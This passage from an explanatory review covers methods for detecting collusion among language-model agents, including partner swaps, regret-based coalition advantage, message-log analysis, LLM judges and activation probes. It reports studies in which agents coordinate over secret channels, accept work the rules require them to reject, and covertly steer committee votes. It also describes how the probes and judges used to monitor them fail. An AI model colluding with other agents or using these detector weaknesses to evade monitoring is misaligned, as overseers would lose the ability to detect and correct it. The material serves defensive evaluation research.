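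The versions should be equally hard, and the operator should assign them to agents at random. The method also needs tasks whose answers depend on details that the operator can change. It identifies copied answers, so it provides little evidence about whether agents share general advice on how to solve a problem.

### Copying from anyone

The tests so far don't show whether A and B have an arrangement or whether A would copy from any agent it could reach. The operator can distinguish these cases by pairing A with C, a fresh copy of B's model, and B with D, a fresh copy of A's model. All the pairs can communicate.

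Suppose A and B still correlate at 0.92 when paired, but A and C correlate at 0.81 and B and D at 0.80, close to the level when the agents work in isolation. The new partners have the same training as the old ones, so the difference comes from something specific to A and B, such as a plan in their memories. If A and C also correlate at 0.92, A may be taking answers from whichever agent is available. This resembles the exchangeability test for bidders, except that the operator chooses the pairings instead of waiting for them to vary.

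*Sticky Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion between language-model agents persists after their partner changes or their incentive disappears. In its game, two agents each accept or reject the other's work. The work never fits in the two rounds of 200-character messages they can exchange, so the rules require them to reject it. But each agent gets 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work was correct, so accepting usually earns more points.

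Fresh agents reject by default in this game, so if agents keep accepting after an intervention, the new situation is unlikely to be the cause. The experiment also includes pairs that never receive a reward and pairs whose reward continues. Because agents may merely repeat what they did recently, a control for inertia cuts off each history before the first joint acceptance and changes the rules to permit a verdict based on the partner's summary.

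An operator who swaps partners needs similar controls. If A continues to accept poor work from a new partner, it may be trying to restart the old arrangement, or it may have learned that accepting is normal. The same run can also count differently depending on the measure. *Sticky Collusion* reports the share of episodes in which both agents accept, the share of runs with at least one such episode, and the share of runs in which both accept in all episodes or all but one. A run with one joint acceptance in five episodes counts as 20 percent towards the first measure, fully towards the second, and not at all towards the third.

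### Permitted cooperation

Agents in contact with each other can become more alike because they are cooperating as the operator intended. The operator can distinguish this from collusion by checking who gained and who lost. Nakamura and colleagues' auditing framework, Colosseum, uses tasks for which they can calculate how well the agents could have done.

In one task, each agent represents an engineer and claims one job from a shared list. The group earns more points for completing more jobs and more urgent ones, and loses points when a job suits its engineer badly or two agents claim the same job. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible result. If the best assignment would earn 100 points and the agents earn 88, their overall regret is 12.

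Nakamura and colleagues also calculate regret for each agent, meaning how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. They then compare the suspected coalition with everyone else:

coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the coalition

Suppose two coalition members have regrets of 1 and 3, and the other agents' regrets average 7. The members' average regret is 2, so the coalition advantage is 7 − 2 = 5. The members did better for themselves than the others did, relative to the choices each agent had.

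An operator who measures only overall regret or only coalition advantage could miss one kind of collusion. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that controlled supplies and pursued their own reward usually gained an advantage, while overall regret stayed about as low as in benign runs. When Nakamura and colleagues told such coalitions to damage the system even at their own expense, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the coalitions did worse.

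Incompetent agents have regret too, so regret does not prove coordination. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare each result with normal operation. In one experiment, they gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without hinting that they should collude. In the control runs, all the agents shared one public channel. They tested nineteen models on the same ten sets of starting conditions, with and without the private channel.

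GPT-5.4, a language model, rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The private channel raised the rating by 0.51 on average (95 percent interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval was wide (−0.52 to 1.19), so the channel may have had no effect on what the agents achieved. Advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its joint reward, advantage increased for 15.

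The higher judge scores are weak evidence of collusion. On one of the judge's three scales, a score of 2 still means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". In one unprompted private message, an agent suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, which would help the whole group. The judge's rankings of transcripts agreed with people's more closely on whether collusion had occurred (rank correlation 0.67) than on whether agents had tried to tamper with other agents' decisions (0.37) or to persuade, deceive or manipulate them (0.42).

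Across models, the change in judge score had little relation to the change in coalition advantage. With the unprompted private channel, the correlation was −0.24 and not significant. Some agents talked in ways that looked collusive without gaining anything, while others gained an advantage with messages that looked harmless. Nakamura and colleagues examined one failed plan among agents running Kimi K2 to see whether the other agents had claimed the best jobs before the colluders could. Letting the colluders choose first barely helped them, and they passed over better choices that were available.

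GPT-4.1 mini is a possible exception to the average result. Across 50 sets of starting conditions, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues call this result exploratory because they chose the model for its large increase in the first experiment. They also cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

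Colosseum requires the operator to know the best possible joint result and which agents might form the coalition, but most benchmarks with separate tasks have no joint result to optimise. An operator could still use the isolated runs to estimate what each agent achieves alone, then check whether contact benefits the suspected pair at anyone else's expense.

### Matching choices without contact

Message logs can show that agents were in contact, which scores cannot. They also record the order of events, which can support or rule out copying from a particular message. If A sends "task 14: C" at 10:02 and B submits C at 10:05, B may have copied. If B submitted its answer at 10:00, it did not copy from that message.

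Zeng and Rudzicz analysed 1,869 messages that colluding pairs sent through a secret channel in 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing game. They searched for phrases typical of several kinds of planning. About 93 percent of messages contained phrases typical of strategic directions, such as "let's target" and "I suggest", and every kind of planning appeared in every game. They conclude that the agents used the channel systematically to coordinate. "I suggest" is also common in honest teamwork, so the count alone is weak evidence. The pairs' explicit discussion of targeting players outside their alliance is stronger evidence.

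Even an explicit message does not show that contact changed the result. Suppose A sends B the answer C, and B then submits C. If B chooses C in 90 percent of runs without contact with A, it would probably have done so anyway. The log shows that A tried to share the answer, but an evaluator needs the isolated runs to judge how much difference the message could have made.

The absence of a suspicious message is also hard to interpret. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated 1,000 attempts by committee members to steer a vote towards an option the evidence did not support. In 57 percent of the attempts, no colluder argued for that option in the public discussion before the vote. Most of these attempts failed, but an operator checking whether anyone had tried would have found little in the public record.

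The operator's choice of which part of the record to read can matter as much. Rose and colleagues ran 480 rounds of a game like the one in *Sticky Collusion*, and at least one agent wrongly accepted its partner's work in 229 of them. The agents' written justifications and reflections mentioned collusion in only two of those 229 rounds, according to a language-model judge. Mohsin and Rahman found that in published runs of the same kind of game, the agents discussed their collusion openly in the message channel, so a simple word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89.

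AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every colluding case ranks above every honest one. The two findings are compatible because they concern different runs and text. Rose and colleagues also note that some of the 229 rounds may reflect poor judgement rather than deliberate collusion.

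Some operators cannot see private messages or the inner workings of agents that belong to other organisations. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation that combines agents' visible text, timing and tool use. The paper's results are placeholders until measurements are made, so it is not yet evidence that such a detector works.

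### Instructions and decisions

An operator that runs the models can look at their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model, such as whether it is colluding. Rose and colleagues tested probes on their own benchmark, NARCBench, which consists mainly of simulated committees.

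Each committee has four agents and votes between two options. In the collusion runs, two agents receive secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. Rose and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the colluding agents from honest ones and used it to give each agent a suspicion score. They combined the four scores in several ways. One method takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the second method gives 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7.

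The best methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees in subject areas that the probe had not seen in training. On six different kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news reports, detection was well above chance but less useful in practice. With the Llama 3.1 70B model and a 1 percent false positive rate, the best method caught 38 percent of the collusion runs. If 100 of 10,000 groups collude, that method would flag 38 of them, along with 99 honest groups.

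The probes transferred poorly to collusion that nobody had requested. On the 480 rounds of the accept-or-reject game, the best of five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were at about 0.5, which is chance level. Rose and colleagues infer that a probe trained on agents told to collude may miss collusion that arises without instructions.

Mohsin and Rahman point out that every colluder in NARCBench has been instructed to collude and no honest agent has. A probe can therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decides to do. To test this, they gave some agents the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that the agent had decided not to take part. The NARCBench probe did no better than chance at telling the colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46).

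Mohsin and Rahman next trained a probe of their own with refusers among the honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but it could have done so by detecting the extra sentence. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

| Detector | Groups compared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probe | Colluders and refusers | 0.46 |
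| Mohsin and Rahman's probe | Colluders and refusers | 1.00 |
| The same probe, instruction removed | Colluders and refusers | 0.61 |
| Message length, speaking order and similar features | Colluders and agents with no special instruction | 0.88 |
| The same features | Colluders and refusers | 0.54 |

The removal is an imperfect test because it gives the probe unfamiliar input. The drop was also smaller in other settings, where the AUROC after removal was between 0.75 and 0.80. But another result supports the same conclusion. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the probe still flagged 59 percent of the runs in which agents received the instruction but never acted on it.

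Another problem is that the main NARCBench task scores each committee after the vote, as Mohsin and Rahman point out. On their benchmark, a rule that flags any committee where somebody voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it. An operator who combined such a detector with suspicious scores would count the same evidence twice, since both depend on the outcome.

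Each of these detectors learned whatever differed between the groups its designers compared, and score-based tests have the same weakness. For example, if only the suspects have a message channel, such a test may detect honest teamwork and mistake it for collusion. The comparison group should therefore have the same opportunity to communicate as the suspects, and match them in everything else except the collusion.

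Mohsin and Rahman came closest to this by giving agents the same instruction and leaving the decision to them. They trained a probe to separate agents that joined from those that refused, so it could not rely on the instruction. With the instruction removed, the probe distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, which suggests that the activations contain some information about the decision itself. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the best version of the probe caught 45 percent of collusion attempts. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private, so it too had trouble telling permitted cooperation from collusion.

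Mohsin and Rahman also trained some agents to pursue the colluders' goal without any instruction in the prompt. The probe that had fallen to 0.61 ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold they had set for a 1 percent false positive rate, it also flagged 21 percent of runs with honestly trained agents and 28 percent of runs with untrained ones. An operator would have to reset the threshold using honest agents from the new setting before relying on the probe's flags.
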